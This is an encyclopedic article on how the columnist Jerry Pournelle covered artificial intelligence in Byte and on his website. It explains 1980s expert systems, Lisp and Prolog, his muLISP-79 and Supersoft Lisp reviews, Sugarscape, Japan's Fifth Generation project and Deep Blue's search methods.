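# Jerry Pournelle on artificial intelligence in Byte and on the Chaos Manor website

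## Pournelle, his columns and the artificial intelligence of the 1980s

Jerry Pournelle (1933–2017) was an American science fiction writer and computer journalist. From July 1980 he wrote a column about small computers for Byte, a popular and highly technical American computer magazine, and after 1998 he kept a daily journal on his own website. Both took their best-known name from his house in Southern California, which he called Chaos Manor. His years at Byte overlapped with a commercial boom in artificial intelligence (AI), when companies began to sell programs that gave specialist advice and the programming languages used to write them.

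Pournelle came to computers from the social sciences and aerospace rather than from programming. He took two degrees in psychology at the University of Washington, the second with a specialty in experimental statistics, and a doctorate there in political science in 1964. The author's note to his first column, in Byte (1980), also lists a degree in engineering, which is not among the three from Washington. He spent fifteen years in the aerospace industry. At Boeing he ran the human factors laboratory, which studied how people cope with machines and extreme conditions, and at North American Rockwell he was associate director of operations research, the mathematical analysis of plans and decisions. This background prepared him well to judge whether a person could do useful work with a machine, but it gave him no special standing in AI research. He began writing on a computer in 1977, and in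 1984 Byte described him as virtually its only writer who merely used computers and did not design them.

### The column and its rule

According to Byte's editors, Pournelle telephoned to propose a "funny, frank (and occasionally irascible)" series about the goings-on at his house, to run every two or three months, and they agreed. The contents page of the July 1980 issue, *Computers and Education*, listed The User's Column as a "semiregular column of hardware and software reviews". The second instalment followed in December. In a website post from about New Year 2012, Pournelle recalled that the column had started as a loose series of articles and became a fixture because Carl Helmers of Byte liked it.

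The old title was still in use in January 1984, according to the issue summary in Megalextoria's *BYTE (January 1984)*. That June the magazine renamed the column Computing at Chaos Manor and gave readers' letters their own section, Chaos Manor Mail. Byte's last print issue came out in 1998, according to Megalextoria's *Byte* (2022), a retrospective on a fan blog. In *Jerry's Kids*, published in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal in August 1999, Michael Swaine described Byte as online-only, with Pournelle still reviewing on its site. In 2006 Pournelle moved the column to his own site, Chaos Manor Reviews. His daily journal, View from Chaos Manor, ran alongside it. He had kept something similar in the 1980s on GEnie, a dial-up online service. The web version mixed his own entries with readers' mail on politics, space and fiction as well as computers.

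Pournelle set out the column's rule in the first instalment. A friend had complained that too many computer reviews read like rewrites of the manufacturer's specifications, and Pournelle promised that "with rare exceptions I won't discuss anything I haven't installed and implemented here". He warned that this limited his scope. He could not discuss what his machines would not run, and he was unlikely to discuss what he had no use for, although he had many uses for a computer in an author's accounts, mailing and filing. His equipment limited him more than his needs did. His main computer, Ezekiel, was a Cromemco Z-2 with 64 kilobytes of memory, and the well-known AI programs of the day ran on much larger machines in universities and companies.

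The rule divides his writing into two kinds of evidence. When Pournelle reported on a program he had installed, he could say what it did, on which machine, and where it broke down, and another owner of the program could check him. When he wrote about a laboratory, a government programme or the future of thinking machines, he had no such test and relied on reading, conversation and general judgement. Such passages are good evidence of what he believed at the time but weak evidence about the machines. The words "with rare exceptions" allowed for them in Byte, and a journal that ranged over politics and space travel could hardly have kept to the rule at all.

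Even Pournelle's reports of using products need to be read with some care. Swaine noted that many companies sent him products hoping for a kind mention, and that he sometimes solved problems over lunch with the program's author or by having an engineer friend drop by to solder a jumper onto the circuit board. Ordinary buyers didn't have that help, so his success with a program doesn't show that they could get it working, though his complaints carry more weight when he failed even with help. He could also be unreliable about material he had in front of him. He once faulted a book on software design for not saying what should be done about bad software, and Swaine pointed out that the preface explains why the practical detail is missing.

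### How an expert system works

The AI product most likely to reach a small computer in those years was the expert system, a program that gives specialist advice by applying rules taken from human experts. Richard Duda and John Gaschnig, who had worked on one for mineral prospecting, explained the method in the September 1981 issue of Byte, *Artificial Intelligence* (McGraw-Hill). They assumed that people solve real problems mostly by recognising a familiar pattern and remembering what to do about it, and seldom by reasoning from first principles. A program can imitate this if somebody writes the patterns down as if-then rules.

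Such a program has three parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, which the builders usually get by interviewing experts for weeks or months. The working memory holds the facts of the case at hand. The inference engine, which Duda and Gaschnig call the rule interpreter, matches the rules against the facts and contains nothing about the subject. Because the rules are separate from the engine, the builders can replace one set of rules with another. William Clancey at Stanford replaced the rules about blood infections and meningitis in a teaching program, GUIDON, with rules about lung disease, and it tutored students in the new subject.

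Duda and Gaschnig printed a complete small program that identifies animals with fifteen rules. Four of them are enough to follow the engine at work:

- Mammal rule: if the animal has hair, then it is a mammal.
- Carnivore rule: if the animal eats meat, then it is a carnivore.
- Tiger rule: if the animal is a mammal, is a carnivore, has a tawny colour and has black stripes, then it is a tiger.
- Cheetah rule: if the animal is a mammal, is a carnivore, has a tawny colour and has dark spots, then it is a cheetah.

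Suppose the user is thinking of a cheetah, and the engine has two hypotheses to try, tiger first.

1. The engine looks for a rule that concludes "tiger" and finds the tiger rule. Its first condition is that the animal is a mammal, which is not yet in memory, so this becomes a smaller goal.
2. The mammal rule would settle that goal if the animal has hair. No rule concludes "has hair", so the program asks the user. The answer is yes, and the engine records that the animal is a mammal.
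3. The next condition is "carnivore". The carnivore rule leads to a question about meat, the user again answers yes, and the engine records a second conclusion.
4. No rule concludes anything about colour or stripes, so the program asks about both. The animal is tawny but has no black stripes. The tiger rule fails, and no other rule leads to a tiger.
5. The engine turns to the cheetah rule. Three of its four conditions are already in memory, so the program asks only about dark spots. The user says yes, and the program announces a cheetah.

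This procedure, which works back from a hypothesis to the facts that would support it, is called backward chaining. An engine can also chain forward. It starts from the facts, applies any rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusion to memory and scans again. R1, a program that worked out how to assemble orders for Digital Equipment's VAX computers, used a version of forward chaining. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, used backward chaining.

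The user can also answer a question with "why". In the printed sample run, the user does this when the program asks about black stripes, and the program displays the tiger rule and the conditions already established. Giving reasons takes almost no extra work, since the program only has to display the rule it is applying, and the same display helps its builders find faulty rules. The full fifteen-rule program was not very efficient. It needed nine questions to identify the cheetah, partly because it tried three birds first, when four well-chosen questions could have been enough.

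Experts' rules are rarely as clear-cut as rules about stripes and spots, so the larger systems attached numbers to them. In one MYCIN rule, a blood culture, the shape and staining of the bacteria and the patient's serious burns count as weak evidence that the organism is pseudomonas, with a strength of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. PROSPECTOR, the mineral program, used two multipliers on the odds of a rule's conclusion. For one rule they are 320 if the geologist finds a certain altered mineral and 0.001 if it is absent. If the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, finding the mineral would raise them to 3.2 to 1, a probability of about 76 percent, and its absence would cut them to 1 to 100,000.

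The animal program had none of this, and Duda and Gaschnig called it "at best a toy". MYCIN had about 450 rules, R1 about 800 and PROSPECTOR about 1,600. The difference in scale matters for Pournelle because a columnist could type the animal program into a home computer and learn how the method worked, but would not find out from it whether a system of a thousand rules gave sound advice.

### Lisp and Prolog

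Duda and Gaschnig apologised for writing their program in BASIC, which they chose because more personal computers had it than any other suitable language. To check one condition, the engine may first have to check a second, which may depend on a third, so the checking routine has to call itself, a technique known as recursion. BASIC did not support recursion, so the program needed extra code to store each half-finished check and restore it later. Lisp does this automatically, which was one reason AI researchers preferred it.

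Another reason is that Lisp, which John McCarthy devised in the late 1950s, represents both programs and data as lists of symbols. A rule such as `(IF (HAS HAIR) THEN (IS MAMMAL))` is therefore ordinary data that a program can inspect, compare or rewrite. In the same issue of Byte, Ronald Nicol used Lisp to write a calculus program that took a formula apart and built its derivative as a new formula, whereas most programs of the time would have calculated numbers.

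With Prolog, the other main AI language of the decade, the programmer gets an inference engine ready-made. The programmer states facts and rules and then puts a question, and Prolog chains backward through the rules to answer it. The cheetah rule takes one line:

`cheetah(X) :- mammal(X), carnivore(X), tawny(X), dark_spots(X).`

The editorial in Byte's August 1985 issue, *The Amiga*, placed Prolog among the declarative languages, in which the programmer describes a problem and leaves the order of the steps to the machine. In English, a Prolog rule might read "X is a cheetah if X is a mammal, is a carnivore, is tawny and has dark spots". The editors wrote that declarative languages were gaining ground because they suited computers with many processors and because their supporters promised more productive programmers. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed programme begun in 1982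 to build computers for reasoning with knowledge, had adopted this style of programming.

### What Byte's readers learned about AI

AI was a familiar subject in Byte before Pournelle joined the magazine. In August 1979 it had run a set of articles on Lisp, including a design for a version that would run on the Motorola 6800, a cheap microprocessor. The September 1981 issue covered AI much more extensively. Chris Morgan, the editor in chief, had commissioned many of its AI articles at a research conference at Stanford the year before. Robert Tinney's cover suggested a computer reading *War and Peace*. Morgan thought that getting personal computers to understand even rudimentary English would be important to the future of programming, and that machines giving expert advice raised "profound and difficult questions".

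Steven Roberts (1981), an outsider, wrote the general introduction, the cover story *Artificial Intelligence*, after two weeks among researchers at Stanford, and later described himself there as a dilettante. The specialists were confident about narrow tasks. Duda and Gaschnig reported that INTERNIST, a medical program covering 500 types of disease, had correctly diagnosed cases that journals had described as particularly difficult, and that DENDRAL, which works out the structure of molecules, was said to surpass expert chemists in speed and accuracy on the families of molecules its rules covered. Gary Hendrix and Earl Sacerdoti were more guarded about language, arguing that a system that converses in English needs some understanding of human psychology and of the world outside the computer. The issue also reviewed three versions of Lisp for microcomputers, so by the autumn of 1981 a columnist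 bound by Pournelle's rule could at least have tried the researchers' programming language at home.

Phil Lemmons (1985) introduced Byte's April 1985 AI issue in *Artificial Intelligence*. By then, some of the field's best-known figures were writing for the magazine themselves. Roger Schank of Yale and Larry Hunter contributed *The Quest to Understand Thinking* (Schank and Hunter, 1985), whose title stresses minds more than products. Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that people could talk to beings from other planets, provided both sides wished to. He reasoned that any problem-solver faces the same limits of space, time and materials and so will come to think in similar ways, though he called his own arguments very weak. Minsky's article gave readers speculation about machine minds, but no software they could install on a computer such as a Cromemco.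 Pournelle could add a report on what he used at his own desk.

Not all of the discussion of AI at the time was enthusiastic. An editorial in Byte's January issue, *Through the Hourglass* (1985), reminded readers that computers do what people tell them to, and that some fictional computers were villainous in ways that digital electronics could not be. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the field's main American conference in 1984, which Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years, despite all the commercial activity. Scepticism about AI was therefore not unusual for a computer columnist in the mid-1980s, although optimism was also common.

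### What survives of his writing

At least two online archives hold scans of Byte. Both include the July 1980 issue with the first column, and scans of the September 1981, January 1985 and August 1985 issues are also available. No scan of the whole April 1985 issue was accessible in December 2026, nor was any column Pournelle wrote for it, although that month gave him the most obvious occasion to mention AI. The Computer History Museum's catalogue lists Lemmons's introduction to that issue and the article by Schank and Hunter, and Minsky's essay is available separately.

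Even less of the website was available. Its own pages could not be reached on the same date, and the only post found, a copy on another site, is the recollection from about New Year 2012, which concerns word processing. Pournelle also had other outlets where AI would have been a natural topic. From April 1984 to December 1985 he wrote a monthly column for Popular Computing on how small computers were changing society, and his GEnie journal dates from the same decade. With so much missing, a lack of comment on AI in the surviving pages cannot show that he had no opinion on it.

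## Expert systems and AI languages he tried on his own computers

Lisp is the only AI software Pournelle is known to have run himself, and he reported on it in 1980 and 1982. No report by him on an expert system or a Prolog product has been found, but most of his columns have not been searched, so his verdict on expert systems is unknown. In both Lisp reports he discussed the language as a tool for owners of small computers, and he did not describe writing an AI program in either.

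### muLISP-79

In *BASIC, Computer Languages, and Computer Adventures*, his column for Byte's December issue, Pournelle (1980) discussed which language a home user should learn after BASIC. BASIC came with the machine and was easy to learn, but he found it slow and thought it encouraged careless programming. One alternative he had tried was muLISP-79, a version of Lisp that Microsoft sold for small computers.

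Pournelle got his copy of muLISP-79 directly from the Soft Warehouse, the company in Hawaii that had written it. Microsoft was supposed to send him its own versions, for the TRS-80 home computer and for machines running the CP/M operating system, but they were weeks late. He told his readers that he was therefore judging a slightly different package from the one Microsoft's customers would receive. He did not describe the installation or name the computer he used.

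muLISP-79 was an interpreter, which carries out each instruction as soon as the user enters it. Pournelle had reason to value this. His accounting programs were in a compiled form of BASIC, and a comma where the compiler wanted a semicolon could cost him half an hour, because he had to load the text editor, correct the file and put the whole program through the compiler again. With an interpreter he could try something and see at once whether it worked. He thought that most people would have to learn Lisp by playing about with it, and that muLISP-79 made this fairly easy.

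His main example of what Lisp did well was exact arithmetic. He wrote that about three lines of program would give the exact value of 2 to the 55th power, or of 87 factorial (87 × 86 × 85 and so on down to 1), faster than a reader might expect. The first number has 17 digits and the second has 133. In a modern dialect of Lisp, a program for the factorial looks like this:

```
(defun fact (n)
  (if (= n 0) 1
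      (* n (fact (- n 1)))))
```

The last line multiplies *n* by the factorial of *n* − 1, which the function finds by calling itself. Given 87, it calls itself for 86, then for 85, and so on until it reaches 0, where the answer is 1. It then does the 87 postponed multiplications, working back up to 87.

Pournelle thought the same feature, functions that could call themselves, made Lisp hard to read. It let programmers pack a page of instructions into one line, and they enjoyed challenging each other to say what the line did. He could write Lisp that ran and understand it at the time, "but hours later it's gibberish". Comments were hard to add, and Lisp programmers traditionally left them out anyway. Earlier in the column he had warned that a BASIC program needed a lot of remarks if its author was to understand it six weeks later. Being able to understand his old code mattered to him because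 he kept adding features to his own accounting programs.

Pournelle concluded that nothing was better than Lisp for certain purposes, including AI, but that it was too obscure for general programming. He recommended muLISP-79 to people who liked playing with powerful languages, but warned that they might not use it much "after the first wave of enthusiasm".

Pournelle also complained about the muLISP-79 manual, though a better one would not have made old Lisp code easier to read. Buyers needed an introduction to Lisp as well as instructions for this version, and the manual was not presented as both. He thought the best way to learn Lisp was personal tuition at Stanford or MIT, and the next best was a set of teaching programs on an MIT computer. He knew of no good commercial textbook.

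Pournelle's praise for Lisp's speed is weaker evidence than his complaint about reading it. He called Lisp one of the fastest languages he knew, often close to assembly language, which is written almost directly in the processor's own instructions. But he gave no timings for Lisp, and interpreters are usually slower than compiled programs. For BASIC, he reported that a sort that took three and a half minutes in one version took under 20 seconds with Microsoft's compiler. His remark that Lisp suited AI rested on how widely researchers used it, since he reported no AI work of his own.

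### Games with some intelligence in them

The games in the December 1980 column came closer to AI than his Lisp examples did. Pournelle wrote that when small computers first appeared, the fun was in writing a game and "seeing just how smart you could make the machine". By 1980 people could buy games that were worth playing for their own sake.

One of these was Zork, an underground treasure hunt in which the player types commands in English. Four programmers at MIT had written the original in a language similar to Lisp. Pournelle called its parser, the part that interprets commands, "highly intelligent" because it understood much that the older game Adventure could not. He had spent many hours with the original on a PDP-10, a large computer from Digital Equipment. He had tried the home computer version less thoroughly because he could not copy its disk by normal means and was afraid of damaging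 his only one. His praise for the parser was therefore based mostly on playing the game on a machine that few of his readers owned, and he gave no examples of commands it understood or failed to understand.

He had played Invasion Orion, a space battle game against the computer, more heavily. He found it realistic, with strategy and tactics mattering more than luck, and noted that players could adjust the ships so that the computer did not routinely crush a beginner. He was annoyed that the computer could take several minutes to plan a move in his favourite scenario, and that he could not walk away in the meantime because it showed the results of the battle only once. The game was written in BASIC, and he thought a compiler might speed it up.

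He took much the same approach to two programs that played the board game Othello. They made the same searches and played at the same level, but the one written in C took up about 8 kilobytes and the one in compiled BASIC more than 20. He used them to compare the languages and did not say how well they played.

### Two more Lisps in 1982

By August 1982 Pournelle had partly changed his mind. His column in Byte (1982) (listed as *Semidisk, Software Tools, the BDOS Blues, Power, and LISPs* in the University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of Byte Magazine*) mentioned a recent conference on space development in Los Angeles where John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had spoken. He wrote that several Lisp programmers had also taken up a challenge of his and impressed him with accounting and library programs that prompted the user and handled errors properly. He said he had long accepted that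 people interested in AI had to learn Lisp, and he thought anyone hoping to make a living in computing should probably take any chance to learn it.

The working accounting programs answered only part of his earlier objection that Lisp was too obscure for everyday jobs like accounting. Skilled Lisp programmers had written them, and a program can be pleasant to use even if its owner cannot read the code. Pournelle still complained about the baffling lines of code that Lisp programmers handed each other. He also passed on Walt Bilofsky's opinion that Lisp was ideal for quick, rough versions of a program, as a breadboard is for trial circuits. Bilofsky had an interest in promoting Lisp, since he had founded the Software Toolworks, which sold one of the two Lisps in the column.

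The Software Toolworks version of Lisp cost under $40, and Pournelle presented it as a cheap way for readers to find out whether the language interested them. The other, from Supersoft, cost $150 for CP/M machines, or $75 to $100 for the TRS-80. On first inspection he thought it might be the best Lisp for small computers, and it looked more complete to him than Microsoft's.

Supersoft's Lisp kept part of itself on disk and read pieces into memory when it needed them. This left more memory free for functions that call themselves, but some functions ran slowly while the computer fetched them from disk. Pournelle wrote that "it really wails" with Semidisk, a memory board that imitated a disk drive, or a similar product. His praise for its speed therefore assumed hardware that a buyer of the $150 package might not have. He also found the manual poor. It described every function but had no index.

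Supersoft claimed that its product was a complete version of Lisp 1.5, an MIT dialect, with additions. Pournelle admitted that he did not know Lisp well enough to verify this and could only say that his copy worked. He could be more demanding when he knew the subject better. In the same column he tried Power, a utility program whose makers said it could intercept a notorious CP/M error message. He followed their test instructions and still got the message. The manual referred him to a section that contained only a few lines of assembly code, and he offered sixpence to anyone who could tell him what they meant. He reported no comparable test of Supersoft's Lisp, so he probably meant only that it ran whatever he tried.

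### Expert systems and Prolog

By the mid-1980s Pournelle could have tried an expert system at home without spending much. A dealer's advertisement in the June issue of Byte (1985) listed Insight 1, a tool for building expert systems on an IBM PC, for $95. Exsys, which handled probabilities and could explain why it asked a question, cost $275. Among the Prologs, Prolog-86 cost $125 and came with tutorials and a sample expert system, while M Prolog cost $725.

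Other people wrote about AI in that issue. Michael Fichtelman wrote an article on a small expert system, *The Expert Mechanic*, and Bruce D'Ambrosio reviewed M.1, a product for building expert systems that came with a seminar. Pournelle's column, *From the Living Room*, included a disk-drive tester, a Zenith portable computer, printer fonts and the merits of two processor boards.

The University of Utah list, which is far from complete, has similar examples from other years. J. L. Weiner and Dick Pountain wrote about Prolog in late 1984, and in November 1986 Robert Schalkoff reviewed muLISP-86, a later version of the Lisp that Pournelle had tried in 1980. Pournelle may have had no reason to write about subjects that Byte's specialists were already covering.

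Two advertisements by the software company Borland weakly support the same conclusion. In February 1987 Borland advertised its database program Reflex in Byte (1987), quoting Pournelle's opinion from the previous November that Reflex and a companion product "may be the best bargain in software today". In the April issue of Byte (1987), it advertised Turbo Prolog by quoting Bruce Webster, another regular writer for the magazine, who had told anyone interested in AI to spend the $100. Borland presumably chose whichever quotation would sell the product, so its use of Webster only slightly suggests that Pournelle had not praised Turbo Prolog in print.

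In a report on Insight 1 or Turbo Prolog, Pournelle could have shown whether an owner with no training in AI could write a few dozen rules and get useful advice from them. This would have been worth knowing, since suppliers were by then selling the tools to such people. The report would have revealed little more about large systems such as R1 than Duda and Gaschnig's animal program did.

### Help from suppliers

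Michael Swaine observed that companies gave Pournelle help that ordinary buyers did not get. This applies to the Lisp reports, since muLISP-79's developers supplied his copy themselves. In one clearer case from the same columns, Pournelle told Microsoft's representatives at a 1980 computer fair that its BASIC compiler lacked a command for listing the files on a disk. Two weeks later he received an updated version that had one. He still argued that even if Microsoft fixed every fault in the compiler, the result would be BASIC, with limits he called severe.

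By 1985 he often had such help. Hewlett-Packard sent him four font cartridges for its LaserJet printer, but he could not follow the instructions. When people from the company telephoned, he read the instructions aloud, and they confused an engineer who already knew how to use the cartridges. A colour monitor would not work with his Zenith portable until Zenith's technical staff explained that he had the wrong cable. He was also a test site for the computer manufacturer CompuPro, and his friend Tony Pietsch had written Pournelle's favourite text editor to specifications from Pournelle and the novelist Larry Niven.

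Pournelle would presumably have answered such criticism by saying that he wrote as a user, not as an engineer. He told a friend who disliked BASIC that he did not care about elegance and wanted to get his jobs done quickly. He passed over Forth and Stoic because they were for people who already worked in assembly language and "this is, after all, the User's Column". He also declined to judge the current versions of Pascal because he had not yet installed any, although people he respected told him that they ran. He was also open about much of the help, so readers could allow for it.

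Some of the special treatment Pournelle received also benefited other customers. Microsoft's new command was available to everyone who used the compiler, and Hewlett-Packard told him that it would rewrite its instructions. Suppliers could do less to help him with Lisp. They could send a working copy or an updated manual, but he had trouble reading the language, and he thought a student needed a teacher for that.

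## His comments on AI research, Japan, Deep Blue and the future of machine intelligence

Searches found hardly any comments by Pournelle on AI research beyond his remarks on Lisp and a passing mention of John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky in 1982. The closest he came to reporting on research was a June 1997 column about a simulated society. Searches found nothing by him on the Fifth Generation project, Deep Blue, whether machines could think, robots replacing workers or dangerous machines, and no dated forecast to compare with the AI of 2026.

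Other people's reactions to Japan's project and Deep Blue do survive. McCarthy's are the most useful because he reviewed a book on each, and they show how much an informed sceptic could tell at the time.

### An artificial society on a PC

Pournelle's June 1997 Byte column was titled *Of Supercomputers, Sound Files, and Sugarscape*. According to the contents page, the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science had inspired him to try building an artificial society on a PC. Sugarscape was the best-known program of this type. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, had published it in 1996 to study how simple rules for individuals can produce patterns in a whole population.

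The program fills a grid with sugar, more in some places than in others, and scatters agents across it. Agents differ in how far they can see and in how much sugar they burn each turn. On its turn an agent looks along the rows and columns as far as it can see, moves to the free square with the most sugar and takes it. Suppose an agent holds 5 units, burns 2 a turn and can see free squares with 1, 3 and 4 units. It moves to the square with 4 and ends the turn with 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. An agent that runs out of sugar dies. In one well-known run the agents started with fairly similar amounts, and after a while most had little and a few had a great deal, although the rules contained nothing about inequality.

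The agents in this basic version of Sugarscape neither learn nor plan, so it is some way from machine intelligence. Still, it was a natural project for a columnist with a doctorate in political science, and it fitted his rule about installing things better than most research did. He could have run a small version on an ordinary PC and seen whether rich and poor agents appeared, but he couldn't have learned from it whether inequality among people has the same causes. Byte's summary mentions only an attempt, so it is unclear how far he got.

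Byte usually left AI research to specialists. The University of Utah list for the 1980s includes a 1985 article by Geoffrey Hinton on networks that learn, and one from October 1987 by William Jones and Josiah Hoskins on back-propagation. In that method, a network produces an answer to an example, and the program works backwards from the error to adjust the strength of each connection, so nobody has to interview an expert and write down rules. The division of work continued in the 1990s. In January 1995, according to the university's list for those years, Pournelle discussed modems and networking while Andrew Singleton and Russell Kay reviewed books on artificial life and genetic programming. Learning networks later displaced hand-written rules in most AI work, but it is unclear whether Pournelle took any notice of them in the 1980s.

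### The Fifth Generation project

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981 and described it as a national effort to develop highly innovative computers for the 1990s (Warren, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*, 1982). The name came from the usual way of counting computer generations: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then a vaguer fourth generation, a term that came more from the trade press. The fifth was to combine advances in chips, databases, AI and interface design. According to Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, the aim was to build computers that communicated and handled knowledge more as people do.

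Work began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with about 40 researchers and a ten-year plan. They aimed to build machines that ran logic programs, such as those written in Prolog, on many processors at once. An ordinary computer checks the four conditions of the cheetah rule one after another, while a parallel machine can give each condition to a different processor and test the tiger rule at the same time. The processors still have to cooperate. In a search for the cheetah in a zoo, one processor may find a mammal and another a carnivore, but the answer is useless unless they have found the same animal. The project aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical steps a second, at least a thousand times what computers of the time could manage.

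Many Americans saw the project as a challenge to their computer industry. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States would fall behind without an organised effort of its own. That August, the Christian Science Monitor's review *The great race* presented the subject as a contest for dominance in information technology. Gaines wrote that the announcement was a shock at first, but that Western researchers quickly redirected their work to match it.

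McCarthy reviewed the book in 1983, and the magazine Reason published the review in its April 1984 issue. Haddad (1984) reprinted it with McCarthy's permission in *fifth generation*, a message to an online discussion group. McCarthy expected the Japanese to succeed in building parallel machines for logic programs, which he regarded as straightforward engineering. He was much more doubtful about the larger aim of intelligent computers, because common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. When he visited the institute and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

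McCarthy also disagreed with the more alarmed Americans about what to do. The Apollo programme could follow a detailed plan because its engineers knew from the start roughly what they had to build. In AI nobody knew which research would matter, so he preferred to fund good proposals from individual researchers. His field was common sense, so he would have benefited from more money for basic research.

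His technical forecast was nevertheless good. By the time the main project ended in 1992, after spending roughly $400 million, the institute had built working parallel machines and a good deal of software for them, but no computers with anything like general intelligence. The government gave the software away, and the machines had little commercial success, partly because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that companies had little reason to buy special hardware for logic programs.

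Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that the Japanese were serious and well organised, but they relied too much on the project's own timetable. A computer columnist in 1983 could not have tested a machine that did not yet exist, but he could have asked, as McCarthy did, which parts of the plan people already knew how to do.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. It was the third match in a series, and Kasparov had won the first two. He easily beat an earlier version, Deep Thought, in two fast games in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997), and he beat Deep Blue over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. Lake (1997) reported that for the third match IBM's team built hardware that could analyse 200 million positions a second, improved the way the program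 scored positions and gave it more chess knowledge.

Deep Blue chose its moves mainly by brute-force search. It looked at its own possible moves, then the replies to each, then its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line on such things as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the kings. It had to assume that Kasparov would choose the reply that was worst for the machine, so it could not simply head for the position with the highest score.

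Suppose that Deep Blue can play move A or move B, and that Kasparov has two replies to each. Positive scores are good for the machine:

| Deep Blue's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | What Deep Blue can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −1 |

Move B could lead to the best position in the table, but only if Kasparov blundered, so the machine plays A. After scoring A at +0.5, it can reject B as soon as it has evaluated the first reply, because Kasparov could use that reply to hold B to −1. This saves it from evaluating the position worth +3.

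This shortcut, known as alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of time in a full-scale search. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side, or eight in all, leads to about 2.25 trillion final positions (35 to the 8th power). At 200 million a second, the computer would need more than three hours to examine them. If it always examined the strongest moves first, pruning would cut the number to about 3 million, which would take a small fraction of a second. No program orders its moves that well, but good ordering and special hardware let Deep Blue search about six moves ahead for each side, and much further when one move forced the next.

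People agreed about how Deep Blue worked but not about whether to call it intelligent. An article on the Washington Examiner website argued that brute force was not AI, because AI meant getting a machine to imitate human thinking, and that machines of that kind had failed at chess. Chabris (1997), a former editor of American Chess Journal, judged Deep Blue by its results and called it one of the greatest chess players of all time. Lake was also impressed, but did not think the victory brought people close to HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*.

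In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong to tell his students, only the year before, that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but he rejected the usual reason, that it only calculates. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, and in his view a machine could likewise think about chess without doing it as people do. His own objection was that Deep Blue lacked breadth, since it could do nothing except play chess. This seems a better objection because it does not depend on knowing how people choose their moves.

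McCarthy was less interested in the label than in what researchers had learned. In *AI as Sport* (1997), his review of Monty Newborn's book on computer chess, he wrote that Deep Blue's need for so much computing showed how little people understood about AI. Human players examine far fewer positions, so they must be doing something programmers had not worked out. Early chess programs had copied people by ignoring most moves, but programmers abandoned this as computers became faster.

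Researchers had hoped that chess would give AI something simple to study, as the fruit fly had for genetics. McCarthy complained that they had instead acted like geneticists who bred the flies for racing. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation, so that a team could win only by making its program better at choosing what to examine. He had made a similar complaint about the Fifth Generation project, where he thought the missing discoveries mattered more than powerful machines.

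Byte published its own article on the match, written by Tom Halfhill. Middleton (1998) later copied it to a chess forum in *Kasparov v. Deep Blue revisited*. Halfhill asked whether Kasparov had lost to a computer or to a team of engineers and grandmasters. The question was fair because IBM's team could change the program between games. But the machine still had to choose its moves during play, and none of the people who built it could have beaten Kasparov themselves.

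Pournelle's June column grew out of a meeting held in February, so he had probably finished it before the match. If a later comment praising Deep Blue turns up, it would not necessarily mean he believed the computer could think, because he had called Zork's parser "highly intelligent" in 1980.
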